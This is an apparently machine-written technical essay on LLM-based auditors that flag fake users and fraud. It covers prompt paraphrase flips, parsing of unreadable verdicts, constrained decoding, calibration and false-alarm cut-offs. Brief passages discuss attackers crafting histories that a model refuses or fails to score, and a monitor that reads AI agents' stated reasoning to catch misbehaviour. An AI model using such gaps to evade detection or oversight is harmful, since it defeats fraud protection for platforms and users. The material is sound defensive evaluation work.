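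Examples can affect scores more than definitions do. In tests by Li, Dou and colleagues, adding an example answer labelled 5 changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores, although agreement with people improved. When the example had a lower score, several models tended to give other answers that score too. A sample fake user in an audit prompt might have a similar effect.

None of the studies described here varied the order of the items in a user's history. In a loosely related test, Xu and colleagues reordered the criteria in a prompt, which changed one criterion's average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

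The payment tests with and without a user's earlier transactions are direct evidence that some history is better than none, but they don't show how many items are enough. Shortening a history can remove all the evidence that a user is fake. For example, if five of a fake user's 166 films are the promoted ones, a random sample of 20 films will include none of those five about 52% of the time.

### Two versions of one prompt

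Both of these invented prompts could be used for the user with seven famous films and *Harbour of Glass*.

Version A:

> You are a security auditor protecting a film site from attackers. Rate this user from 1 to 5, where 5 means most likely genuine. Then explain your rating.
>
> Ratings: [eight films with stars, in no particular order]

Version B:

> You review user records for a film site. Most users are genuine. They often mix famous films with a few obscure ones, and several people may share an account. Some accounts exist only to promote or bury a film.
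>
> First describe the evidence on both sides in no more than three sentences. Then give one score:
>
> 1: strong signs of manipulation that ordinary habits do not explain
> 2: manipulation is more likely than ordinary use
> 3: the evidence is balanced or too thin
> 4: ordinary use is more likely than manipulation
> 5: strong signs of ordinary use
>
> Ratings, oldest first: [eight films with stars and dates]

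Version B removes the attacker from the role to avoid biasing the model towards judging users fake, but it still explains what a fake account is for. The description of normal users is meant to stop the model from treating one obscure favourite as proof of fraud. The reasoning comes before the score, so the score can draw on it. The definitions specify how to score thin evidence, which one model might score 2 and another 4 under version A. The dates add evidence about timing.

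The sentence "Most users are genuine" is true of the whole site, but it may be false of users whom filters have already flagged as suspicious. A platform that uses such filters should change or remove the sentence.

Version B changes both the information the model is given and the amount of evidence required for a low score, so some verdicts *should* differ from version A's. Running only these two versions won't show which change caused a different verdict. To find out, a platform has to make the changes one at a time.

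### Counting the flips

A platform can test whether its chosen prompt depends too much on wording by running several paraphrases on the same labelled users.

1. Collect genuine and fake users like those the auditor will actually judge. If filters choose the suspects, the test users should have passed through the same filters.
2. Write about five paraphrases and have someone else check that they mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark after a review found several faults, including a "paraphrase" that reversed the meaning of the answers.
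3. Run every version with the same model, settings and cut-off, and run the original prompt twice.
4. For each version, count the verdicts that differ from the original run, and report the false alarm rate and detection rate.

The second run of the original is necessary because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), ten runs of the same prompt gave average flip rates between 2.9% and 7.6%, depending on the judge and the order of the two answers it compared. A few cases can account for much of the instability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists flip rates for GPT-4o-mini from 0% on some questions to 46% on another, so it helps to record which users' verdicts flip as well as how many.

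The next table shows invented results for 1,000 genuine users and 100 fakes. The last column gives the precision the platform could expect if it had one fake for every hundred genuine users.

| Prompt | Changed verdicts | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 2.0% | 90% | 31% |
| Original, second run | 11 (1.0%) | 2.1% | 90% | 30% |
| Paraphrase 1 | 33 (3.0%) | 2.2% | 89% | 29% |
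| Paraphrase 2 | 33 (3.0%) | 4.4% | 93% | 17% |

Both paraphrases change 3% of verdicts, 2 percentage points more than a rerun does, but this flip rate doesn't show which way the verdicts change. With paraphrase 1, the auditor newly flags 14 genuine users and clears 12 whom it had flagged before, a difference that could easily be chance. With paraphrase 2, it newly flags 26 genuine users and clears only 2, so the false alarm rate more than doubles and precision falls from 31% to 17%.

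Subtracting the rerun rate can also make an unreliable auditor look stable. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly, the measured effect of paraphrasing the summary prompt fell from 20.6 points to 12.4 because agreement between the model's answers to identical prompts had dropped from 99.8% to 68.4%. They don't interpret results where that agreement is below 90%, and a platform could use the same limit.

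A platform without labelled users can still count flips and compare how many users each version flags. When fakes are rare, a large increase in flagged users will be nearly all false alarms. With one fake per hundred genuine users, switching from the original to paraphrase 2 would flag 243 more users out of 10,100, and 240 of them would be genuine.

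## Structured output: verdicts that cannot be read

A program can apply a cut-off only if it can find a score in the model's answer. In the SemanticShield experiments, the program may have found no score for a few users. That would explain why six of the untrained Llama auditor's 18 detection rates match a total of only 58 or 59 fake users, not 60.

| Test | Published rate, % | Fits | Rate if the missing fakes count as misses, % |
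|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M, Random | 89.66 | 52 of 58 | 86.7 |
| ML-1M, PoisonRec | 91.53 | 54 of 59 | 90.0 |
| MIND, PipAttack | 68.97 | 40 of 58 | 66.7 |
| MIND, CLeaR | 75.86 | 44 of 58 | 73.3 |
| Clothing, Random | 98.31 | 58 of 59 | 96.7 |
| Clothing, CLeaR | 77.97 | 46 of 59 | 76.7 |

Nine of 1,080 fakes are missing, and Li and colleagues don't say why. The filters may never have sent them to the auditor. But the trained model detected 98.33% of the fakes, or 59 of 60, in each of the two MIND attacks in the table, so at least 59 reached the auditor in each attack. If both models judged the same suspects, filtering alone can't be the reason Llama's totals are only 58.

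Unreadable answers are a better explanation, because some genuine users seem to be missing too. The other detectors' false alarm rates all match a whole number of users out of 6,040, but six of Llama's do not. A rate of 0.72%, for example, is possible only if at least 27 genuine users are missing from the total. Leaving out every user with an unreadable answer would produce both patterns. Failed requests would too, and some genuine users' histories may have been too long for the model. These are all inferences from rounded percentages.

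The missing fakes make little difference to the results. For PipAttack on MIND, the detection rate would be 66.7% if the auditor missed both of the missing fakes and 70.0% if it caught both. Counting all nine missing fakes as misses lowers the average for MIND from 86.1% to 85.3%.

A loss of nine in 1,080, or 0.8%, would be normal. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested seven models that had to reply with only a whole number from 1 to 10. The program could not read 0.9% to 2.6% of the scores, depending on the model, and the figure for Llama 3.3 70B was 1.4%.

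### Ways an answer can fail

The examples below are invented. In each, the model is supposed to give its reasoning and then a score from 1 to 5, where 5 means most likely genuine.

| Failure | Example | Rule for the program |
|---|---|---|
| Text around the answer | "Here is my assessment", then a code block with the score inside | Strip the code markers and read only the agreed field |
| Two scores | "Score: 2, or 4 if a family shares the account" | Reject a field with more than one number |
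| Score outside the scale | "Score: 0" | Accept only 1 to 5, and don't change 0 to 1 |
| Words instead of a number | "Score: low" | Reject the answer instead of guessing a number |
| Reversed scale | "Clearly an attacker. Score: 5" | Request a label as well, and reject answers where label and score disagree |
| Reasoning against the label | "Nothing looks unusual. Verdict: fake" | Use a second prompt to classify the reasoning alone, and compare |
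| Refusal | "I can't judge whether a real person is dishonest" | Record a refusal, never a middle score |
| Truncation | The text stops before the score | Check whether the answer reached the length limit |

The mix of failures depends on the model and the prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, *Inside the Unfair Judge* attributes 32% of the failures to truncation, 27% to words instead of numbers, 25% to numbers outside the scale and 16% to ranges such as "7–8". These shares are approximate, because they imply more truncation failures than there were truncated answers. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), 1.3% of responses were unreadable, and nearly half of those contained several contradictory answers. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models for moral verdicts on people, which is closer to auditing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often refused on ethical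 grounds, while Llama 2 13B often added long explanations that contained both "good" and "bad".

A parser that always returns a score can do more damage than one that fails, because nobody notices when the score is wrong. The parser in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) accepted the first whole number from 1 to 100, whatever else the answer contained. With a similar rule, an auditor's program would read "On a scale of 1 to 5, this user is a 4" as a score of 1 and flag the user.

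A program that searches a judge's reply for the label "correct" can find it inside "incorrect". In a trial described in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), this bug produced 190 verdicts of "correct", 10 of "retracted" and none of "incorrect", which gave a very small model a perfect score on trivia. The researchers fixed it by matching whole words and testing for "incorrect" first. An auditor using the labels "authentic" and "inauthentic" could have the same problem and label every fake authentic. Matching whole words would fix that, but the program would still misread "not authentic". The researchers recommend checking the verdicts for impossible totals before trusting any of them.

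*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that models judging comments in computer code sometimes gave answers that were valid JSON, a standard format with named fields, but contained no usable information. A program that checks only the format would accept these answers.

### Allowing only valid answers

Constrained decoding prevents several of these failures by controlling which tokens the model can produce. Software such as Outlines turns the required format into a set of states, as *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) explains. The state after each token determines which tokens may come next. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. If $P(t)$ is the model's own probability for token $t$, and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens,

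$$P_{\text{constrained}}(t)=\frac{P(t)}{Z}\quad\text{for } t \text{ in } A,\qquad Z=\sum_{t'\in A}P(t').$$

Suppose that after "Score:" the model gives "low" a probability of 0.45, "I" 0.15, "2" 0.30 and "3" 0.10. Only the numbers 1 to 5 are allowed, so their total probability, $Z$, is 0.40. Dividing by $Z$ gives 2 a probability of 0.75 and 3 a probability of 0.25. This is a sensible correction because "low" and 2 mean much the same.

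Now suppose the model is about to refuse, and gives "I" a probability of 0.97, "3" 0.02 and "5" 0.01. The constraint raises the probability of a 3 to 0.67, so the program will probably record an ordinary-looking score for a user whom the model was not going to judge. The low $Z$, only 0.03, is the warning sign. A platform with access to token probabilities could treat answers with a very low $Z$ as unreadable, although none of the experiments described here tests this.

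*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that the constraint can't make the correct answer less likely, as long as the format allows that answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. The proof divides the answer's original probability by the product of the $Z$ values along the way, none of which is above 1. The constraint can also make wrong answers more likely if they fit the format. The proof counts an unreadable answer as wrong, whereas a platform could have sent it to a human reviewer.

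Constrained decoding prevents surrounding text, two scores in one answer, words in place of numbers and numbers outside the scale. It doesn't prevent a reversed scale or reasoning that contradicts the label, and answers can still be cut off. When Qwen3.5-2B had to reason and answer inside a JSON object, Nguyen and colleagues could read only 88.4% of its answers to school maths problems even with the constraint, probably because the others reached the 600-token limit.

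*ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding, but that each supports only some types of format. A 369-field format for financial filings never produced a valid answer. An auditor needs only two or three fields, so this limit should rarely matter.

### Does a strict format make verdicts worse?

The concern goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which found that strict formats lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. The paper also found that Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on a set of medical diagnoses when it had to answer in JSON, and suggested that limiting the possible answers helps with classification. The software company dottxt replied the same year that the comparison between constrained and free answers was unfair.

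Later experiments separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on questions in maths, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% with free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of valid answers from 55.7% to 92.2% without raising accuracy.

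Newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when Lee and colleagues requested a format. However, enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in maths by 59 percentage points. The model produced validly formatted output, but instead of solving the problem it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt the same and found that constrained answers were at least as accurate as unconstrained ones. Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. On the school maths problems, constraining the output raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 0% to 86.7%, but the program could parse only 0.2% of the model's unconstrained answers. It rejected valid JSON inside a code block, which a more tolerant parser would have accepted.

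Their small test with film reviews is closer to auditing, because the four models had only two labels to choose from, positive and negative. Restricting the output to those two words left the accuracy of three models unchanged and raised the fourth's from 94.6% to 94.8%. When the software allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad", but the prompt still requested the original labels, accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points. A platform should therefore use exactly the same labels in its prompt and its constraint.

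Very small models can do much worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Enforcing a JSON object with room only for an answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a separate test, one of these models had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. All its entries were valid with or without the constraint, but the constraint lowered the share with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

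This result may not contradict the proof, which assumes that the format allows the answer as the model would have written it. Enforcing a different field order or spacing changes the text that the model continues from, and a small model may be sensitive to that. Ray doesn't identify the cause.

Even a large model can still lose accuracy when its output format is constrained. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), which had models produce records such as orders and invoices, constraints lowered the first-try accuracy of Hermes 4, which has 405 billion parameters, from 92.5% to 35.0%. They raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75%. Other results show little effect. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), enforcing the format changed three models' accuracy by between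 −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Output in a valid format can still contain wrong values. All 21 models in that benchmark passed its JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

For an auditor, the safest design is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the score at the end. Nguyen and colleagues did this within a single answer, using fewer than 15 extra tokens. Lee and colleagues used a second prompt to convert a free-form answer into the required format. Compared with requesting the format from the start, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. A platform should still compare its own users' scores with and without the constraint, because none of these experiments involved judging user histories.

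### What to do with an unreadable verdict

Researchers can leave unreadable answers out of an evaluation, as *Inside the Unfair Judge* did, but a platform has to decide what happens to the user. The earlier example had 10,000 genuine users and 100 fakes, with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. If 2% of the answers in each group are unreadable, 200 genuine users and two fakes are left without a verdict.

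| Policy | Fakes flagged | Genuine users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry, if every retry works | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Treat as genuine | 88 | 196 | 31% |
| Treat as fake | 90 | 396 | 19% |
| Send to a person who is always right | 90 | 196 | 31% |

Treating unreadable answers as fake catches two more fakes than treating them as genuine, but it flags 200 more genuine users. Treating them as genuine does little harm in this example, but it gives attackers a reason to create histories that the model fails or refuses to score. Sending them to a reviewer would avoid both problems, but the reviewer would have to read 202 histories to find two fakes.

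Having a person review unreadable answers makes more sense after filters like SemanticShield's. In the earlier example with assumed numbers, the filters passed on 60 fakes and 302 genuine users. If 2% of the model's answers about these users were unreadable, a person would have about seven histories to read, and on average one of them would be fake.

Retrying is a sensible first step, but repeating the same prompt may repeat the failure, especially if the program always takes the most likely output. A second prompt that contains the model's reasoning and requests only a score is more likely to work. The platform should limit the number of retries and record them, because a score obtained on the fifth attempt, after a refusal, is weak evidence about the user. Retries also don't fix wrong answers in a valid format, as Ray points out.

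*Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* used another policy for models that made repeated estimates. If retries failed, the program kept the previous estimate. A platform that audits users every month could keep last month's verdict, but a newly sold account would then keep its former owner's good record.

A capable model and a tolerant parser can almost eliminate unreadable verdicts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) would have counted them as failures, but its parser, which removed code markers and took the first JSON object, successfully parsed all 72,620 answers.

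A low overall rate of unreadable answers can hide a high rate for one group of users. In the study of code comments, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters almost always gave readable answers, but often failed to when it had to reason step by step in Greek. If a platform counted unreadable answers as verdicts of "fake", it could ban Greek-speaking users because of a formatting problem, so it should track the rate separately for each language.

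## Setting the cut-off: from scores to decisions under a false-alarm limit

The platform has to choose the auditor's score at which it treats a user's behaviour as fake. Li and colleagues in the recommender experiments and Tan and colleagues in the payment experiments used equivalent cut-offs, since a genuineness score below 3 becomes a fraud score of 4 or more when the scale is reversed.

Neither paper gives a reason for this cut-off. Tan and colleagues set aside 2,000 labelled transactions from each dataset for validation, but describe using them only to tune the trained tabular models. These transactions could have helped to choose a cut-off for two of the datasets, since they would have included about 120 frauds from CCFRAUD and 70 from IEEE-CIS, but the other two datasets would have had only about three. The paper's appendix calls the output a "calibrated fraud score", but the experiments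 did not measure calibration, and the same cut-off flagged nearly everything on one dataset and very little on another.

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 sources on language models for fraud detection and investigation, including the payment study by Tan and colleagues, and found no calibration evidence in any of them. Its definition of such evidence was fairly broad, although accuracy alone did not qualify. A paper could test whether its probabilities matched observed frequencies, whether its threshold was reliable, or how the error rate changed as the model left more cases undecided.

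Gabani coded the sources alone, with no independent check, and the collection stops in May 2026. A later spot check found one paper that did report calibration, but for the task of picking out names in text. Feng and colleagues also measured calibration for their fine-tuned bot detectors, so such evidence exists for closely related tasks.

### What each score is worth

To choose a cut-off properly, an auditor first has to find out how many users with each score are fake. In an invented example, an auditor has scored 10,000 users whose status the platform knows, and 100 of them are fake.

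| Genuineness score | Fake users | Genuine users | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| 2 | 30 | 80 | 27% |
| 3 | 12 | 800 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 6 | 4,000 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.04% |

This auditor ranks users very well, with an AUROC of 0.96 for separating fake from genuine, but nearly three quarters of the users with a score of 2 are genuine. The chance that a user is fake falls by a factor of 18 between scores of 2 and 3, but by a factor of less than 3 between scores of 1 and 2.

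The next table shows what each possible cut-off would do.

| Scores flagged | Users flagged | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50% | 0.2% | 71% |
| 1 and 2 | 180 | 80% | 1.0% | 44% |
| 1 to 3 | 992 | 92% | 9.1% | 9% |
| 1 to 4 | 4,998 | 98% | 49.5% | 2% |

Both papers used the cut-off in the second row. It looks reasonable here only because of how these invented scores are spread. If most genuine users had scored 2, it would have wrongly flagged them.

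### Weighing the two kinds of error

No row in that table is best for every platform, because the choice depends on how bad each error is. Write $C_F$ for the cost of a false alarm, $C_M$ for the cost of missing a fake, and $p$ for the chance that a particular user is fake. Flagging the user is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so it costs $(1-p)C_F$ on average. Passing the user costs $pC_M$ on average. Flagging is cheaper when $pC_M>(1-p)C_F$, which rearranges to

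$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. The costs don't have to be in money, and only their ratio matters.

Suppose a missed fake is three times as bad as a false alarm. The dividing line is then 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The chance of a fake is 71% at a score of 1 and 27% at a score of 2, so the platform should flag both. Adding up the harm from errors, with a false alarm counted as 1 and a missed fake as 3, gives the same answer.

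| Scores flagged | False alarms | Missed fakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 170 |
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 20 | 160 |
| 1 to 3 | 900 | 8 | 924 |

Whether to flag users with a score of 2 depends on the share of them who are fake, 27%, not on the 44% precision of the whole flagged group. The group's precision is higher because it includes the much more suspicious users with a score of 1. A platform that looked only at overall precision could keep adding weaker cases while the average still seemed acceptable.

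The platform doesn't need to know exactly how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In this example, flagging scores 1 and 2 is the best policy whenever a miss is between 2.7 and 67 times as bad as a false alarm. The range is wide because so few users with a score of 3 are fake. If false alarms are worse than misses, the best policy may be to flag no one. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives the example of a false alarm that is four times as bad as a miss, which means flagging only users who are at least 80% likely to be fake. In this example, even users with a score of 1 are below that threshold.

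*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) reports a similar result for a real classifier. The paper weighted false alarms from 1 to 50 times as heavily as misses. Above a weight of 30, the weighted error was lowest at a cut-off probability of 1, so the classifier no longer separated vandalism from ordinary edits. The formula's cut-off also did not give the lowest weighted error in practice. The formula assumes that $p$ is a true probability, and many classifiers' outputs are not.

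The platform can get around this by first converting its scores into observed frequencies, as in the example. Or it can skip the formula, try every cut-off on labelled users and keep the one with the lowest total misclassification cost, a method that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) calls thresholding. With five score levels, there are only six policies to compare, including flagging nobody and flagging everybody.

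The consequences of a decision can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $12 payment if the chance of fraud is above 39%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. A platform could likewise require stronger evidence to ban a ten-year-old account than one opened yesterday, although this would also help attackers who buy old accounts.

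### When fakes become rarer

Suppose the same site has 10 fakes instead of 100, and the auditor scores each kind of user as before. On average, five fakes will have a score of 1, along with the same 20 genuine users. The chance that a user with a score of 1 is fake drops from 71% to 20%. For a score of 2, it drops from 27% to 3.6%. Both are below the 25% line, so the platform should flag nobody. Missing all ten fakes costs 30, while flagging the users with a score of 1 would cost 35.

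Elkan proved the general rule for such changes. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a user is fake divided by the chance that the user is genuine. If the base rate changes from $b$ to $b'$, the new chance $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

For a score of 1, the old odds of a fake are 50 to 20, or 2.5. With a tenth as many fakes, the odds fall to 0.25, which is a 20% chance of a fake.

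The detection rate and false alarm rate are the same before and after the change, so a platform that monitors only those two would not notice that its cut-off had become too loose. Without any new labels, it could still see that the number of users with a score of 1 had fallen from 70 to about 25. But this drop is only a hint, because the rule assumes that only the base rate has changed. A new attack whose fakes mostly score 3 would also leave fewer users with a score of 1, even if the number of fakes had not fallen.

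Filters like SemanticShield's also change the base rate, but the formula can't correct for their effect on which genuine users remain. A platform with filters should therefore count fakes at each score only among the suspects left after filtering.

### Turning five levels into probabilities

Recalibration means replacing an auditor's scores with better estimates of the chance that a user is fake. For a five-level score, the simplest method is to replace each level with the matching frequency from the table above, so every 1 becomes 71%, every 2 becomes 27%, and so on. *Probability calibration*, part of the guide to the scikit-learn machine-learning library, uses the same kind of count to check a classifier. A five-level score doesn't need to be grouped into bins first, because each level already serves as one.

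Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead. It is a logistic regression on the genuineness score $g$,

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta g)}},$$

in which labelled users determine just two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For the invented users, the best fit is roughly $\alpha=3.6$ and $\beta=-2.5$.

| Genuineness score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of frequencies | 71% | 27% | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.04% |
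| Platt scaling | 76% | 20% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.01% |

The two sets of estimates are close, but they fall on opposite sides of the 25% line for a score of 2, so the platform flags those 110 users if it uses the table and passes them if it uses the curve. Platt scaling uses all the labelled users to estimate each level, which helps when labels are scarce. However, it assumes that each step on the scale multiplies the odds by the same amount, which isn't quite true of these scores.

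Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being fake never rises as the genuineness score rises, and finds the closest fit to the labels under that condition. In the example, the share of fake users already falls at every step, so isotonic regression returns the table unchanged. In a small sample, the share might rise from one score to the next. If three of seven users with a score of 1 were fake (43%), and six of 11 with a score of 2 (55%), isotonic regression would merge the two levels and give both 9/18, or 50%.

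The scikit-learn documentation advises against using isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 labelled cases because it tends to overfit, or follow chance patterns in the sample. That advice covers scores of any kind, and a score with only five levels leaves much less room for overfitting. But when fakes are rare, even 1,000 users chosen at random may include few with certain scores. In this example, about seven would have a score of 1 and about 11 a score of 2.

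Even with the full 10,000 users, the platform can't be sure that the true share of fakes at score 2 is above 25%. Of the 110 users with that score, 30 are fake, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 36%. Narrowing the margin to two percentage points either way would take around 1,900 users with that score, or about 170,000 users chosen at random.

It is much cheaper to choose users by score. The platform can pick a random sample of the users with a score of 2 and investigate only those, because the question is what share of *them* is fake. It must not choose equal numbers of known fakes and known genuine users and count within each score, since that would make every score look far more suspicious than it is. (Elkan's formula can undo this if the platform knows the real base rate.)

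Accuracy also matters most near the cut-off. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that with fixed costs, a score needs to be calibrated only at the cut-off, because the order of the scores settles every other case. A platform with a 25% cut-off doesn't need to know whether a score of 5 means 0.04% or 0.01%. If the share at score 2 is close to 25%, a wrong decision about those users adds little to the total cost. In the example, passing them raises it from 160 to 170.

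None of these methods can separate users who received the same score from the auditor. Of the 110 users with a score of 2, 30 are fake, and recalibration gives all 110 the same new number. Platt scaling also keeps the levels in order as long as higher scores go with fewer fakes, so AUROC remains 0.96. Isotonic regression keeps the order or merges levels. A table of frequencies can swap the order of two levels, but this helps only if the higher of the two scores really does go with more fakes. In a small sample, the swap is more likely to be due to chance.

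Scores can still be useful when they are inaccurate as probabilities. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, an old and simple classifier, tends to produce probabilities much too close to 0 or 1 but still ranks cases well. He recommends finding its cut-off by experiment. The token probabilities of some language models are also too extreme, so a platform might need a cut-off of 0.98 instead of 0.5.

### A limit on false alarms

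All of this requires labelled fakes, which a platform may not have. It may still have plenty of users it trusts, such as customers with years of verified purchases, and it can use them to fix the false alarm rate in advance. The platform decides that the auditor may flag, say, 1% of genuine users, scores a sample of the trusted users, and sets the cut-off so that no more than 1% of the sample is flagged.

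Srivastava and Paul (September 2026) used this method in *Agentic Commerce Bench* to test fraud detectors for AI agents that buy online services. Most of the fraud targets the agents, for example when a genuine seller charges more than the quoted price. The traffic was synthetic, though based on figures from a real payment system, and most of the detectors were not language models. They fitted the cut-offs on training traffic that contained no attacks, and never used the detection rate to adjust them.

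A cut-off set this way can't be tailored to known attacks, so its false alarm rate should stay the same when attackers change their methods, provided that genuine behaviour doesn't change. Across three independently generated sets of traffic, the detectors flagged 6.5%, 7.6% and 7.2% of clean sessions, all below the 10% limit.

A false-alarm limit does not guarantee that the detectors will catch much fraud. With a limit of 10%, they did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud. They caught only 3% of overcharging, because honest prices also vary and the fitted cut-off allowed charges of up to 1.45 times the quoted price. Across all kinds of fraud, the detection rate was 26% with a limit of 1%, 44% with a limit of either 5% or 10%, and 69% with a limit of 20%. Srivastava and Paul stress that a detection rate is close to meaningless unless the false alarm rate is reported with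 it.

One of their comparisons shows why costs still matter. A language model that read the agents' stated reasoning caught 26% of four kinds of misbehaviour, with a false alarm rate of 13.3%. A list of text patterns caught 20% with no false alarms. Srivastava and Paul conclude that neither is better without a cost model, and the cost rule shows what such a model would have to say. With one bad case per hundred good ones, the language model would be worth its extra false alarms only if a miss cost more than about 200 times as much as a false alarm. (The ratio would be lower if the pattern list's true rate isn't zero. A separate test found no false alarms in 80 texts, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3.8%.)

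A false-alarm limit is hard to apply to scores with few levels. In the invented example, flagging scores 1 and 2 gives 100 false alarms among 9,900 genuine users, or 1.01%. Under a strict 1% limit, the platform can flag only users with a score of 1, which lowers the detection rate from 80% to 50%. Srivastava and Paul had this problem with a second, stricter cut-off for blocking payments outright. They wanted to block at most 1% of clean sessions, but more than 1% had the highest possible score, so the only cut-off that strictly met the limit would have blocked nothing. They accepted a small excess and reported the actual rates of 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5%.

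The sample of trusted users also has to be large enough. If the auditor flags none of 80 genuine users, its false alarm rate could still be almost 4%. The platform could be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1% only if the auditor flagged none of 300. The sample should also resemble the platform's ordinary users. Long-standing customers may look more genuine than newcomers, so a cut-off fitted to them could flag far more newcomers than intended.

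If the trusted users include a few fakes, the cut-off will usually be too strict. Suppose the platform treated all 10,000 users in the example as genuine and limited false alarms to 1.5%. Scores 1 and 2 together make up 1.8% of users, so the platform would reject a cut-off that flags both scores, although the real false alarm rate is only 1.0%. This error at least protects genuine users. LoRec's cut-off at the average score also needs no further labels, but it puts no useful limit on false alarms.

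### Seven detectors with one limit

If a platform runs several checks on each user and sets a separate false-alarm limit for each, the overall false-alarm rate can be much higher than any single limit. Srivastava and Paul used seven detectors, which checked such things as prices, duplicate charges and an agent's past spending. When each detector was allowed to flag 10% of clean sessions, the system as a whole sent 47% of clean sessions for review.

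Each detector was within its limit, but a session goes to review if *any* detector flags it. If the detectors made their mistakes independently, the chance that a clean session would get past all seven would be $0.9^7$, or 0.48, and the review rate would be

$$1-0.9^7=0.52.$$

The actual rate is slightly lower, presumably because some sessions set off more than one detector. If all seven had always flagged the same sessions, the rate would have been 10%, and if no two had ever flagged the same session, it would have been 70%. To keep seven independent detectors to 10% overall, each could flag only about 1.5% of sessions.

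Srivastava and Paul solved this by combining the detectors' results into one score and applying the false-alarm limit to that score. This is better than dividing the limit equally among the detectors, because it uses the measured overlap between them instead of a guess.

The same thing can happen with a single auditor. A platform might run five paraphrases of a prompt and flag a user if any of them returns a verdict of "fake". If each paraphrase has a false-alarm rate of 2%, the combined rate could be from 2% to 10%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Requiring a majority of the five would usually lower the combined rate, but under either rule the platform has to measure the rate for the final decision.

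### Two cut-offs, with a person between them

With a single cut-off, the auditor has to classify every user, including those they are unsure about. *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (Guéneau, Celisse and Delange, 2025) uses two cut-offs. The method dismisses accounts scoring below the low cut-off as genuine and sends those above the high one to analysts as likely fraud. The scores came from a neural network trained on three months of each company's transactions, not from a prompted language model, but the cut-offs would work with any score.

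They chose the high cut-off by limiting the false discovery rate, the share of flagged accounts that turn out to be genuine. This rate equals 1 minus precision and differs from the false alarm rate. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which estimates the false discovery rate at each possible cut-off and flags as many accounts as the limit allows.

For the invented users, suppose the platform will accept up to 40% of flagged users being genuine. In a sample of known genuine users, 0.2% had a score of 1 and 1.0% had a score of 1 or 2. In a new batch of 10,000 users, the platform should expect about 20 genuine users with a score of 1. The auditor has given that score to 70 users, so about 29% of them are genuine, which is within the limit. For scores 1 and 2 together, the estimate is 101 genuine users out of 180, or 56%, which is over the limit, so the platform flags only the users with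 a score of 1.

Like a false-alarm limit, this method needs no labelled fakes, but it also adapts when fakes become rarer. With a tenth as many fakes, only 25 users would have a score of 1. About 20 of them, or 80%, would be genuine, so the platform would flag nobody. The published formula counts only genuine accounts with a strictly more suspicious score, which works when ties are rare. With a five-level score, it would always flag everyone with the most suspicious score, so the platform has to count genuine accounts with tied scores too, as the example does.

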